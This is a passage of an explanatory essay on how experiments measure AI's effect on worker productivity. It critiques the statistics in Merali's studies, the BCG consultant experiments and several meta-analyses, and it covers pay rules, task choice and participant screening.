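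Suppose half of a group works on a slow task that pays $0.50 per minute without AI, and the other half on a quick one that pays $1.50. AI adds $0.50 per minute to both. The average without AI is $1.00, so the gain is 50%. If the software lists the slow task first and uses it as the reference, the constant is $0.50, and dividing by it gives a gain of 100%. If the software lists the quick task first, the constant is $1.50, and the same data give a gain of 33%.

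The constant is also imprecise because it describes a small part of the sample. Its standard error is $0.277, so its 95% confidence interval runs from $0.14 to $1.23, and dividing the $0.56 gain by those limits gives a range of 45% to about 390%. The 146% for TEPM is calculated the same way, as $1.060 ÷ $0.727, and the confidence interval around that constant includes zero. The raw TEPM averages are $1.34 without AI and $2.30 with it, a gain of 71%.

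Dividing the adjusted gains by the human-only averages gives adjusted percentage gains of 57% for EPM and 79% for TEPM. The adjusted dollar gains need no correction, and both are statistically significant.

#### Why average time barely changed

Completion times fell much less than a 50% gain in EPM would suggest with base pay fixed at $15. People without AI averaged 1,600 seconds. People with AI were 101 seconds (6%) faster, or 143 seconds (9%) faster after adjusting for occupation and task. The standard errors are 125 and 116 seconds, so the experiment does not show that AI shortened the average task. The confidence interval for the unadjusted difference runs from a 22% reduction in time to a 9% increase.

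Dividing $15 by the average times gives $0.56 per minute without AI and $0.60 with it, a gain of 7%. The 50% gain is in the mean of individual rates, and it differs from the 7% because of the spread in completion times. For example, ten people would match the AI-assisted group's averages if one finished in 3 minutes, two in 5.5, three in 15 and four in just under 48. Their average time is 25 minutes and the mean of their individual rates is $1.47 per minute, more than two thirds of which comes from the three fastest.

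| Figure | Without AI | With AI | Gain | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported EPM | $0.69 | $1.24 | 81% | Gain relative to one occupation and task |
| Average EPM | $0.98 | $1.47 | 50% | Mean of individual rates |
| Base pay ÷ average time | $0.56 | $0.60 | 7% | Ratio of totals |
| Reported TEPM | $0.73 | $1.79 | 146% | Gain relative to one occupation and task |
| Average TEPM | $1.34 | $2.30 | 71% | Mean of individual rates, with bonuses |

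A company that pays for a whole team's hours gains only the 7%, and the true gain could easily be zero. The 50% instead supports the claim that AI let some people finish much faster than almost anyone did without it. EPM doesn't show whether those people used AI skillfully or carelessly, because all passing work counts the same.

Excluding submissions graded below 2 probably matters little here. The standard errors imply that about 145 of the 437 passing submissions came from people without AI and 292 from people with it. In each group, that is roughly nine in ten of the submissions graded above zero.

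#### Speed or quality

Merali attributes 52.6% of the gain in TEPM to speed and 47.4% to quality, counting the rise in base pay per minute as speed and the rise in bonus pay per minute as quality. But working faster also raises bonus pay per minute. Someone who earns the bonus on every task and halves the time per task doubles their bonus pay per minute with no change in quality.

The raw averages allow a better split between speed and quality. Without AI, people earned 37 cents of bonus per minute for every dollar of base pay per minute, and with AI they earned 56 cents. The growth in TEPM is the product of a 50% gain from speed and a 14% gain from quality (1.50 × 1.14 = 1.71). Quality accounts for 20% to 30% of the increase in dollars, depending on which change comes first in the calculation. This split still depends on the mean of individual rates, so the speed gain again comes mostly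 from the very fast submissions.

#### Agentic and non-agentic tasks

AI raised TEPM by $1.58 per minute on non-agentic tasks and by $0.34 on agentic ones, a difference that Merali reports is significant (p = 0.043). EPM rose by $0.83 and $0.18, respectively, and grades rose by 0.82 and 0.27 points. None of the gains on agentic tasks differs reliably from zero.

The difference in average time saved does little to explain so wide a gap in earnings per minute. AI saved 171 seconds on non-agentic tasks and 105 on agentic ones, a difference of 67 seconds with a standard error of 236. The difference in grades could also be chance (p = 0.11). The earnings gap therefore comes largely from which type of task had the very fast submissions. This makes sense because a chatbot can write a complete memo about a steel supplier in one answer, while a person still has to open the spreadsheet and draw the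 Gantt chart.

The statistical evidence is also modest. The p-value of 0.043 is just under the usual 0.05 threshold and is the smallest of several that compare the two types of task. Merali's May 2025 registration lists baseline ability, not task type, as the planned division between participants, although the full analysis plan is not public.

Merali points out that participants could use only text and had limited access to tools, so the experiment may underestimate what AI can do for agentic work. They did not have a tool that could open the documents, run the calculation and build the chart by itself. The result is good evidence that a text-only chatbot helps less when much of the work happens outside the chat window, but it is weak evidence about current agents.

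### Does each year of better models save 8%?

The best-known result from the 2025 experiment is that each year of progress in AI models cuts completion time by about 8%. Merali regressed log completion time on the release date of the model each participant used, measured in months since the release of ChatGPT. The slope is −0.0069 per month, or about −8% per year (p ≈ 0.04).

The regression also includes the people who had no AI, about a third of the results, and counts them as month zero. The slope therefore combines the benefit of having any AI with the benefit of having a newer model, and only the second reflects progress in the models.

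Suppose people without AI take 100 minutes, and three models released 10, 20 and 30 months after ChatGPT each cut that to 90. If the four groups are the same size, a regression that places the people without AI at month zero gives a 3.7% fall in time per year. That entire fall comes from having AI at all, because the newest model is no better than the oldest.

A regression on AI users alone would avoid this problem. The published tables include such regressions for training compute but not for release date. Among AI users, a tenfold increase in compute is associated with 5.9% less time, which could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.31; 95% confidence interval from 16% less time to 6% more). Compute also has no significant effect on EPM, TEPM or grades among AI users, or on time within any of the three occupations. Among consultants, larger models are associated with slower work, though not significantly.

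This matters more because the study was planned as a test of compute. The paper cites the translation experiment's registration number, but a registration from May 2025 fits the later study better. In it, Merali named the effect of log compute on log productivity as the main result. That plan covered sixteen models and 250 professionals, including solicitors and software engineers, each doing three tasks. The published study has thirteen models, three occupations and twice as many people. Researchers often change their plans for practical reasons, but a headline result from a regression other than the planned one needs independent support.

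Merali also breaks the 8% down by type of task, reporting 10.7% per year for non-agentic tasks and 4.8% for agentic ones, and calls these two distinct scaling laws. Only the non-agentic estimate differs significantly from zero, but the difference between the two estimates is smaller than its standard error, so the data are compatible with one common rate.

#### Compute against better methods

Merali also splits the yearly gain between compute and algorithmic progress. Training compute grew about sixfold per year over the period, and multiplying that growth by the estimated effect of compute gives 4.8 of the slope's 8.3 percentage points. Merali attributes the remaining 3.5 points to algorithmic progress, meaning better training methods and data. The claim that 56% of the gain came from compute and 44% from better algorithms is based on this split.

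The subtraction combines estimates from different samples, because the total includes people without AI and the compute part does not. The compute part is also too uncertain to subtract. Its confidence interval runs from about −4 to +14 points, so compute could account for none of the gain or more than all of it. Newer models usually have both more compute and better training methods, so a regression on compute alone attributes some of the benefit of better methods to compute. For these reasons, the 56% figure should not be used as evidence.

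#### What the yearly gain means in dollars

The paper also expresses yearly progress as an increase in earnings of about $14 per hour, or $26 with bonuses. Both figures are affected by the same two problems, placing people without AI at month zero and averaging individual rates. An example shows how much the averaging matters. Someone who earns $15 for a 25-minute task makes $36 per hour, and cutting the time by 8% raises that to about $39, a gain of $3. Merali uses the 81.3% and the 8% to forecast national productivity, so errors in the two percentages also affect that forecast.

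#### The two experiments together

In the two studies, the regressions on compute among AI users best measure the value of a better model. Their estimates are reasonably close. A tenfold increase in compute is associated with about 9% less time in the translation experiment and 6% less in the later one. The precision-weighted average is about 8%, with a confidence interval of roughly 2% to 14%.

That average is more reliable than either number alone, but the translation estimate supplies nearly three quarters of its weight, and that estimate's standard error is too small if each translator used one model throughout. The average is 8% for each tenfold increase in compute, or between 6% and 7% per year with compute growing sixfold annually. An unknown part of that annual rate reflects better methods rather than larger models. The result suggests that better models did save people some time,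 but the rate is too uncertain to project over a decade.

### Strong models and the people using them

For the five non-agentic tasks, Merali also had experts grade 109 responses that eleven models wrote without human help. People without AI averaged 3.52, and people with AI averaged 4.34. The weakest models scored about 3.3 to 3.7 and the strongest above 6, with a gain of 0.51 points for each tenfold increase in compute.

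People averaged about 4.3 whichever model they had, so those with the strongest models did no better than those with the weakest. People with weak models improved on the model's own answers, while those with the strongest submitted worse work than the model would have produced alone.

The estimated change in people's grades is −0.03 points per tenfold increase in compute, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.33 to +0.27. This interval includes a modest improvement, so the paper's word "stagnant" is too strong. But it excludes the models' own improvement of 0.51 points, and a direct test of the difference between the two slopes gives p ≈ 0.01, so people captured at most part of the models' gain.

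Merali interprets this as people pulling good drafts down toward their own level. That may be right, but the grades alone cannot establish it. The AI-assisted average includes everyone who had access to a model, however little they used it, and participants rated their own use at 3.59 out of 5. If a third of the people with a top model had submitted its answer unchanged, at a grade of 6, and the others had ignored it and scored 3.5, the group would have averaged 4.3 without anyone making a draft worse. The remedy would then be to persuade more people to use the model, rather than to ask them to edit less.

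Participants also had a strong financial reason to submit the best models' answers. A person who pasted one in after 5 minutes and got a grade of 6 would have earned $30, or $6 per minute, compared with the average of $2.30. Most people did not do this, which suggests that they failed to recognize how good the answer was or thought that pasting it would break the rules. Some may also have given the model only part of the brief, whereas the graded AI-only answers came from models that received the complete task. Researchers would need to compare each submission with the drafts in that person's chat log to tell these explanations apart.

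Other research often finds the same general pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a continually updated meta-analysis of human-AI collaboration, pools 1,955 comparisons and finds that people with AI outperform people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons where the original studies also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever was better, the person alone or the AI alone (95% confidence interval: 0.18 to 0.52 worse). An earlier meta-analysis by the same team, mostly of older kinds of AI, found a loss of 0.23 standard deviations.

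Results varied enormously between the pooled studies, so the average is a poor prediction for any particular job. The benchmark is also the better of two noisy averages, which tends to be the one raised by luck, so the combination looks slightly worse than it is. But this bias is too small to be the main reason for a loss of 0.35, and Merali's participants with strong models fit the pattern.

The five tasks favored the models because each brief contained nearly everything needed for a good answer, and the participants had no client, colleague or file that the model lacked. In ordinary work, people often know something that is not in the brief, so their editing adds more. The models also date from 2025 or earlier and had no tools. Newer ones would probably write better answers to the same briefs, but their scores could hardly rise, because the best of these models already averaged more than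 6 on a scale that stops at 7.

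## Comparing results across types of task

In Merali's 2025 experiment, AI seemed to raise earnings per minute more on tasks that needed only analysis and writing than on agentic ones. Many other studies also find that AI helps more with some tasks than with others. Ranking results across studies, such as placing a 40% gain above a 10% one, is unreliable because the studies also differ in task length, pay rule, quality threshold, AI model, interface and how well people do the work without help.

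### How equal savings become 40% and 10%

Suppose a chatbot saves a freelancer 8 minutes on an email and 8 minutes on a report. Clients pay $10 for the email and $40 for the report.

| | Email | Report |
|---|---|---|
| Time without AI | 20 min | 80 min |
| Time with AI | 12 min | 72 min |
| Reduction in time | 40% | 10% |
| Earnings per minute without AI | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Earnings per minute with AI | $0.83 | $0.56 |
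| Gain in earnings per minute | 67% | 11% |

A freelancer with one email and one report to finish today saves 8 minutes on each. The percentage of time saved matters more to someone who can find unlimited work of one kind. In 40 hours, they could write 200 emails instead of 120, but only about 33 reports instead of 30.

Task length also affects the percentage of time saved, because using AI adds a fixed amount of time for instructions and checking. If that takes 5 minutes, a tool that halves the work saves nothing on a 10-minute task, 25% on a 20-minute task and 42% on an hour-long one.

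Published percentages also often measure different things. The Decoder, a news site about AI, lists 55.8% faster completion in the GitHub Copilot experiment beside about 26% more completed tasks in three company experiments and 14% to 15% more issues resolved per hour in customer service. The Copilot figure is a reduction in time, while the other two are increases in output. If working hours stayed the same, those increases would mean about 21% and 13% less time per task.

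The 26% estimate is also imprecise. It comes from *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, which combines experiments on 4,867 software developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed large company. The standard error is 10.3 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 46% and includes the customer service result.

### The Boston Consulting Group experiment

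*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which AI improved people's work on one set of tasks and led them to wrong answers on another. The participants were 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), about 7% of the firm's consultants below management level. They used the April 2023 version of GPT-4. The paper describes AI's abilities as a jagged frontier because a model can succeed at one task and fail at another that seems equally hard to people.

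The researchers randomly assigned each consultant to one of two sets of work. In one, 385 consultants developed a new shoe through 18 short tasks, such as proposing ten ideas, dividing the market into segments and drafting a press release. In the other, 373 consultants used a spreadsheet and interview notes to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interviews contained details that changed the answer.

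In each set, all the consultants first did a similar task alone. The researchers then randomly assigned a third of them to work without AI, a third to use GPT-4, and a third to use GPT-4 after receiving videos and documents on how to prompt it.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and prompting guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe tasks: average grade out of 10 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe tasks: share completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
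| Shoe tasks: time to reach the last task | 84 min | 61 min | 65 min |
| Brand case: correct answers | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Brand case: time | 38 min | 31 min | 26 min |
| Brand case: grade for coherence out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

On the shoe tasks, consultants with GPT-4 worked about 25% faster, completed 12% more tasks and got grades about a third higher than those without it. On the brand case they were also faster, by 18% without the prompting guide and 30% with it, but they were wrong more often. The paper's abstract describes them as "19% less likely" to be correct, which is a drop of 19 percentage points, or 23% relative to consultants without GPT-4.

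Graders who did not know the right answer also scored the brand recommendations for clarity and persuasiveness. They gave higher marks to consultants with GPT-4, including those who had chosen the wrong brand. In a study that paid for well-argued reports, AI would therefore have appeared to help on this case.

#### One case under two pay rules

Suppose a client pays $30 for the brand recommendation. With a flat fee, total pay divided by total time is $0.80 per minute without AI, $0.97 with GPT-4 and $1.15 with GPT-4 and the guide, so AI raises earnings per minute by 22% without the guide and 44% with it. If the client pays only for correct answers, the rates are $0.67, $0.69 and $0.69, and the gain from AI shrinks to 2% because the extra mistakes almost exactly offset the extra speed. Neither payment rule accounts for the client's loss from acting on a wrong recommendation, which would be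 more than the fee.

At BCG, everyone who made an honest effort, except the bottom 5%, received recognition that counted toward their annual bonus, and supervisors heard about the top 20%, so the real incentives matched neither rule.

#### How graders change the percentages

Three sets of graders scored the shoe tasks. Business graders put the gain in quality at 30% without the prompting guide and 34% with it. Shoe design experts put it at 36% and 39%. When GPT-4 did the grading, the gains were only 17% and 19%.

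The percentage gain is larger in the business graders' scores than in GPT-4's mostly because the business graders scored the human-only work lower, at 4.4 on average compared with 7.1. The gains in points were similar, at 1.3 to 1.5 for the business graders and 1.2 to 1.3 for GPT-4. The percentage also depends on where the scale begins. On a scale of 0 to 9 instead of 1 to 10, the same 1.5-point gain would have been 44% instead of 34%.

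Expressing gains in standard deviations does not make them comparable across types of task. The gain in the BCG shoe tasks was about three standard deviations of the human-only scores, compared with 0.45 in Noy and Zhang's ChatGPT experiment. But each BCG score averages up to 18 answers, which removes much of the random variation between people. This makes the standard deviation smaller, so any gain looks larger relative to it.

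#### What separates the two sets of work

The shoe tasks included analysis as well as creative writing, and AI raised grades in both, so the experiment does not show that AI is good for creativity and bad for analysis. The brand case had one correct answer, which depended on combining numbers with remarks in the interviews. The researchers acknowledge that using a single case is a limitation. Newer models are much more capable than GPT-4 was in 2023 and may solve this case easily. The lasting finding is that these consultants, working in their own field, often failed to notice when the AI's answer was wrong.

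### Tasks outside people's own skills

The brand case was within the consultants' abilities, since 84% of them solved it without AI. Other experiments test how AI affects people who struggle on their own.

In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave BCG consultants three kinds of data science work in spring 2024: cleaning and combining datasets in Python, checking statistical reasoning, and predicting football results. They designed the tasks so that ChatGPT gave wrong answers on its own but was a useful guide.

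The researchers randomly assigned 986 consultants to the two groups. Each person did two of the three tasks, chosen at random, with up to 90 minutes for each. Of the 986, 573 began and 487 submitted work for both tasks. The AI-assisted group used GPT-4 and was trained to prompt it. The human-only group was trained to use Google and programming sites such as Stack Overflow.

The study's second benchmark was a group of 44 BCG data scientists who did the tasks without AI. The researchers set the group's average score on each task to zero. The scores and times below come from an earlier version of the paper, *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*.

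| | Coding | Statistics | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points behind the data scientists, without AI | 63 | 32 | 43 |
| Points behind the data scientists, with AI | 14 | 12 | 26 |
| Share of the gap closed | 78% | 62% | 40% |
| Time without AI | 78 min | 63 min | 68 min |
| Change in time with AI | −9 min (−11%) | +2 min (+4%) | −14 min (−21%) |

AI improved scores most in coding but saved the most time in prediction. In statistics it raised scores but saved no time. The ranking of the three tasks therefore depends on whether it uses scores or minutes. The 90-minute limit may have hidden some of the time saved in coding, because people without AI used nearly all 90 minutes.

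The expert benchmark helps because the three scores measure different things. The coding score is the share of necessary steps a person got right, while the prediction score is the distance from the nearest data scientist's answer. Points on these two scores aren't comparable, but the share of the gap closed has a similar meaning for each. The benchmark is rough, however, because only about 31 data scientists did the coding task. The 95% confidence interval for the AI-assisted group's remaining gap runs from about 30 points behind the data scientists to 2 points ahead.

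The coding task also shows how much results depend on the quality threshold. The researchers had registered a strict measure of whether the final answer was completely right. Nobody in the human-only group met it, and only five people with ChatGPT did, so the researchers counted correct steps instead. A client who paid only for completely right answers would have paid almost nobody in either group.

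#### The German apprentices

Brosch, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Task Expansion with Generative AI*, studied 673 apprentice IT specialists in their final year of training at twelve German vocational schools. Germany sets a national curriculum for each apprenticeship, so the researchers could separate tasks covered by the apprentices' training from tasks beyond it.

After all the apprentices did the same first task, the researchers randomly gave half of them access to ChatGPT. Each apprentice then did one task from the curriculum and two that required the skills of an early-career software or network engineer. *New Technologies and Productivity* (2025), the experiment's registration, specified 20 minutes per task and a random order, and listed completion time and correct answers as main measures of productivity.

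The paper measures productivity as the share of available points earned. AI raised this share by 26 to 31 percentage points on the tasks beyond the curriculum and by up to 44 points on the task within it, roughly doubling scores. Right after each task, the apprentices answered questions about it without AI. Those who had used AI for the task understood it at least as well as those who had not.

A task can therefore be beyond a person's training but within the model's abilities. AI helped the apprentices with both kinds of task because the model supplied knowledge they lacked. Gains tended to be larger on tasks where apprentices without AI scored lowest. Low scores leave more room for improvement, and access to AI also made apprentices more likely to submit an answer on the hardest tasks. Each apprentice did only three tasks after the first, so this pattern may not extend to other work.

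The apprentices who worked without AI had no internet access, as in their final exams, while the consultants without AI in the data science experiment could search the web. Part of the apprentices' gain may therefore come from having any source of help at all, in which case the gain would be smaller for a freelancer who already uses a search engine.

#### One model, several kinds of question

Even with the same model, interface and measure of success, results vary by task. Xu and colleagues split difficult questions into smaller steps, let GPT-5 mini answer the steps it was confident about, and asked people to answer the rest. This raised people's accuracy by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts, 18 on expert academic questions and 10 on factual questions that required searching. It did not help people detect deception. Each result covers a few dozen questions at most, so the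 exact order of the tasks may be due to chance, but the gap between a 25-point gain and no gain is probably real. The study did not measure time saved.

### Testing whether two effects differ

To show that AI helps more with one task than another, researchers need to test the difference between the two effects. Instead, they often argue that AI helps with only one of the tasks because only one effect is statistically significant. Suppose AI saves 8 minutes on task A and 5 on task B, each with a standard error of 3 minutes. The p-values are 0.008 and 0.10, so only the first saving is significant. But the difference between the savings is 3 minutes, with a standard error of √(3² + 3²) = 4.2 minutes and a p-value of 0.48, so there is no real evidence that AI helps more with A.

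An interaction test examines the difference directly. Researchers analyze both tasks together with this equation:

*Y* = α + β·*AI* + γ·*B* + δ·(*AI* × *B*) + ε

*Y* is the completion time or grade. *AI* equals 1 for people with AI and 0 for the others, and *B* equals 1 for results from task B and 0 for results from task A. β is the effect of AI on task A, γ is the difference between the tasks without AI, and δ is AI's effect on task B minus its effect on task A. A claim that AI helps more with one task than the other is a claim about δ. If the same people do both tasks, the standard errors must account for the correlation between each person's results.

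Merali's grades show why the test matters. AI raised them significantly only on non-agentic tasks, but the gap between agentic and non-agentic tasks could be chance. In the data science experiment, AI saved significant time on both prediction and coding, and the published standard errors imply that the 5.6-minute gap between these savings could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.15). The 11-minute gap between coding and statistics is much more convincing (p ≈ 0.001).

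#### Samples of tasks

An interaction test on two tasks shows whether AI's effects differ between those two tasks. Claims about writing or data analysis in general require several tasks of each type. Suppose the saving from AI has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across writing tasks, and the same across analysis tasks. In a study with only three tasks of each type, the standard error of the difference between the types would be about 8 points, even with thousands of participants. A gap of 15 points could then reflect which tasks the researchers happened to choose.

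### Choosing tasks that suit AI

Researchers rarely choose tasks at random. Dell'Acqua and colleagues tried out their tasks several times to make sure that each was within or beyond GPT-4's abilities, as intended. This was a sensible way to study both kinds of task, but the experiment cannot show how much of a consultant's work is of each kind.

Choosing tasks after seeing their results can also exaggerate AI's benefit. Suppose AI saves exactly 20% on each of 20 tasks, and a small pilot measures each saving with a typical error of 10 percentage points. The three tasks with the best pilot results would show an average saving of about 35% by chance. Retesting those tasks with new participants would remove this bias. But if AI's effect varies between tasks, retesting the best ones would still overstate the benefit for the whole job.

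Surveys that cover many tasks have the same problem with their top-ranked tasks. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) estimates the time saved on 156 work tasks. The largest saving was 11.8%, for problem-solving and data analysis, and the average across all tasks was 1.9%. Ten tasks took longer with AI, mainly physical coordination and handling customer complaints. Because the survey required only 30 people per task, chance probably exaggerates the largest and smallest estimates. Comparing every task with every other would take 12,090 comparisons. If AI had the same effect on every task, about 600 of those comparisons would still show a significant difference at the usual 0.05 threshold.

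### Short tasks and long projects

*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) finds that most randomized trials study simple tasks. These trials commonly find that AI speeds up work but doesn't always improve its quality. Even the more realistic trials are short compared with many freelance contracts. The review cites a trial in which GPT-4 cut law students' time by 22% on average across tasks such as drafting a contract or a client memo.

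A week-long project includes calls with the client, waiting for files and working out what the client wants. Participants in an experiment skip most of this work because the researchers have already written a complete brief. AI may not shorten it. Suppose a 40-hour project contains 8 hours of drafting and AI cuts drafting time by 40%. If everything else takes as long as before, the project becomes 3.2 hours shorter, a saving of 8%.

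Mistakes also matter more in a long project. If each of ten steps is right 95% of the time and nobody catches the errors, all ten are right only about 60% of the time. A consultant who picked the wrong brand on Monday could spend the rest of the week planning how to promote it.

Long projects don't always favor people working without AI. The fixed time spent writing instructions matters less over a week, and an agent may take over a whole stage of the work while its user does something else. A 20-minute experiment cannot measure that benefit. Evidence on longer work is mixed. In the records of 718 firms described earlier, AI raised coding output more than output of finished software, which suggests that gains on individual steps partly disappear before a product is complete.

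### Averages across many studies

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one estimate, usually giving more weight to the more precise ones. *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity* (2025), by the economist Tom Coupé and colleagues, is a meta-analysis of 45 papers about real-life work. Its preferred estimate is that generative AI raises productivity by 17% on average, with large differences between studies. Some evidence suggests that experiments find bigger gains than studies without random assignment, possibly because experiments measure AI's effect more accurately or because their tasks suit AI better.

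*AutoAnalysis*, the 2026 meta-analysis mentioned earlier, is newer and much larger than the other review, but it reports its average gain in standard deviations, which cannot be converted into a percentage gain in productivity without further information. Its scope is also somewhat different, since it covers human-AI collaboration in general rather than only work.

The 17% average in Coupé's review combines studies that differ in task, sector, method and measure of productivity. It is reasonable evidence that AI usually helps on the tasks researchers have studied, but it is a poor forecast for a particular job. If the true effects varied around 17% with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the effect on a new task could plausibly range from a 12% loss to a 46% gain. More studies would make the average more precise but would not narrow that range.

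The OECD review *The effects of generative AI on productivity, innovation and entrepreneurship* also concludes that the benefit depends on the task and the user's experience. To learn how the benefit varies by task, researchers would do better to compare tasks within one well-designed experiment than to compare averages from different experiments.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

One pay schedule should cover both types of task. Researchers can set each fee in proportion to the time the task takes without AI, so that the human-only group earns about the same rate on both. If both tasks paid $20 instead, saving 8 minutes with AI would raise earnings by 67 cents per minute on the 20-minute email above but by only 3 cents on the 80-minute report. Bonuses and penalties for poor work should also be the same share of the fee for both types.

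The same graders also need to grade every task on one scale, and a passing grade must mean the same thing on each. The BCG experiment instead graded the shoe tasks out of 10 and judged the brand case mainly as right or wrong. Without a common scale, comparing people with experts on each task, as Wiles and colleagues did, is a reasonable substitute.

To compare two types of task, researchers should have the same people do both in random order, or randomly assign each person to one. If lawyers draft the contracts and designers draw the logos, researchers can't separate the effect of the task from the effect of the person. Both the apprentice and BCG experiments meet this condition, since the apprentices all did the same three tasks within their specialization and the BCG researchers randomly assigned people to the shoe tasks or the brand case.

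Finally, researchers should report the results in both minutes and percentages, because the unit can change which type of task shows the larger saving. Among BCG consultants who had the prompting guide, GPT-4 saved 19 minutes on the shoe tasks and 11 on the brand case, a difference that is unlikely to be chance (p ≈ 0.01, based on the published standard errors). In percentages the order reverses, with savings of 22% on the shoe tasks and 30% on the brand case, though this difference could be chance (p ≈ 0.13).

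## Comparing results across groups of participants

Two studies can use the same task and chatbot and still get different results because they recruited different people. Participant pools differ in how well people work without AI, how hard they try and how much they value a given fee, and all three affect the measured gain.

### Where participants come from

Survey panels such as Prolific let researchers recruit large numbers of people within days. Ju and Aral (2026), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, recruited 2,234 Americans this way, of whom 48% worked full time and 15% part time. Panel members are used to short online tasks, and researchers usually have to rely on what they report about their occupation and salary.

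Freelancers on marketplaces such as Fiverr, Freelancer and Upwork sell the kind of work being studied. A study posted there looks like an ordinary job, and past client reviews give some evidence of skill. However, incomes vary widely because the freelancers live in many countries.

A company can confirm what its employees do and how long they have done it, and can run the experiment on their real work. But it has already hired for ability, so its staff vary less in ability than the general population. Students and apprentices are easy to reach and similar in age and training, but experiments on them measure how beginners perform.

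Experience with AI also differs between participant pools. In the 2026 study from Argentina, *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, 77% of the more educated participants had used AI before, compared with 68% of the less educated. Merali's consultants, analysts and managers rated their familiarity with AI tools at 3.6 out of 5. Such figures go out of date quickly, so Prolific samples from 2023 and 2026 are in effect different pools.

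### Screening

To enter Merali's 2025 experiment, applicants had to report a salary above $40,000, at least a year in the field and strong professional skills. They then took a survey that tested their attention and competence. About 90% of applicants did not get through.

A screen that admits about 10% of applicants can produce two very different samples. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a study of consultants and only 60 are consultants. A screen that passes 90% of the consultants and 5% of everyone else admits 54 consultants and 47 other people, so nearly half the sample has the wrong job. If instead 400 applicants are consultants and the screen admits only the best 100 of them, the sample contains only consultants, but they are unusually good. Researchers could find out which case applies by giving the same screen to people whose jobs they have verified.

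The sample doesn't represent the profession in either case. The comparison between people with and without AI is still fair because screening happens before random assignment, but the size of the gain may not apply to the profession. If AI helps weaker workers most, a strict screen removes the people who would gain most, so the measured average gain is smaller than the profession's, while a screen that admits outsiders makes it larger.

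Dropout further narrows the group a study measures. In the Argentine experiment, 1,795 eligible people started and 1,174 (65%) finished. Completion rates were similar with AI (64%) and without it (66%), so dropout probably didn't bias the comparison much. The findings still come only from people willing to complete a demanding task on a computer.

### What the fee is worth

The table compares what three studies paid with what participants usually earned, assuming 2,000 working hours a year.

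| Study | Pay in the study, per hour | Usual pay, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Noy and Zhang (Prolific) | $17 on average | About $35 |
| Merali, 2025 (mostly Prolific) | $35 at the average time, $69 with the bonus | At least $20 |
| Peng and colleagues (Upwork) | From $320 for 30 minutes' work to $7.50 for 160 minutes' | About $5 to $10 |

The same fee can lead people to work differently even before anyone uses AI. Merali's pay rule gives $15 for an acceptable report and another $15 for a good one. Suppose an acceptable report takes 20 minutes and a good one takes 40. The extra 20 minutes then pay $45 an hour, which is attractive to someone who normally makes $15 an hour but not to a consultant who makes $80, if such a consultant takes part at all. If AI let both write a good report in 15 minutes, each would earn $120 an hour.

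| | Usually earns $15 an hour | Usually earns $80 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Time without AI | 40 min | 20 min |
| Time with AI | 15 min | 15 min |
| Reduction in time | 63% | 25% |
| Gain in base earnings per minute (EPM) | 167% | 33% |
| Gain with the bonus included (TEPM) | 167% | 167% |

The AI is equally capable in both columns, and the two workers are equally skilled. The time saving differs only because one worker had a reason to polish the report by hand. Including the bonus removes the difference here, but it would not under every pay rule.

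Participants in the Argentine experiment could earn up to 25,000 pesos (about $18) for a session that lasted 21 minutes on average, when the minimum wage was 1,610 pesos an hour. The average payment was 12,500 pesos, or almost eight hours' pay at that wage. People with a well-paid job probably valued this money very differently from people without one, and 22% of the less educated participants had no job, compared with 11% of the more educated.

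### Do weaker workers gain most?

Many experiments find that AI helps the least skilled participants most. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2025) lists ten recent studies that tested this. AI narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker workers in seven of them, including studies of advertising copy, legal work, coding and customer support, and widened it in the other three.

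Some of the differences between groups are large. In the Boston Consulting Group experiment, consultants who scored in the lower half on the first task improved by about 43% with GPT-4, and those in the upper half improved by 17%. In a study of 5,172 customer support agents, an AI assistant raised the number of issues resolved per hour by 15% on average. The increase was 30% to 34% for new or less skilled agents and very small for the most experienced.

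#### The Argentine education experiment

These studies compare people within one occupation or firm, where hiring has already removed many of the differences in education. The Argentine researchers recruited more widely, using three survey panels between September and November 2025. Their sample included 520 people aged 25 to 45 who had finished high school but completed less than half of a further degree, and 654 who had completed more than half.

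Each participant received an email from an imaginary boss about a problem at a café, a food delivery service or a home appliance store. They had to read a short report with a chart and a table, answer three questions about the cause and propose a solution. The researchers randomly gave about half the participants a chat assistant based on GPT-4.1, with the report already loaded. An AI model graded each reply ten times on a 10-point scale, two thirds for content and one third for writing. Two economics students graded a tenth of the replies by hand without knowing who had used AI, and their grades correlated with the model's at above 0.9.

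The scores below are in standard deviations, measured from the average of the less educated group without AI.

| | Less educated | More educated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score without AI | 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Score with AI | 1.24 | 1.38 | 0.14 |
| Time without AI | 10.7 min | 10.4 min | −0.3 min |
| Time with AI | 9.7 min | 8.9 min | −0.8 min |

AI closed about three quarters of the gap in scores between the more and less educated groups. The two groups' gains differed by 0.41 standard deviations (95% confidence interval roughly 0.17 to 0.65), which is strong evidence that the less educated gained more on this task. The chat logs suggest that copying explains the difference. Among people who used the assistant, 70% of the less educated and 60% of the more educated submitted text copied entirely from it. A copied answer is equally good whoever copies it, so widespread copying narrows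 the gap in scores.

The gap in completion time between less and more educated participants did not narrow with AI. AI saved the less educated group 9% of their time and the more educated group 15%, although this difference could easily be due to chance. With a flat fee, earnings per minute, calculated from average times, would rise by 10% and 17% respectively, so the more educated group would appear to gain more.

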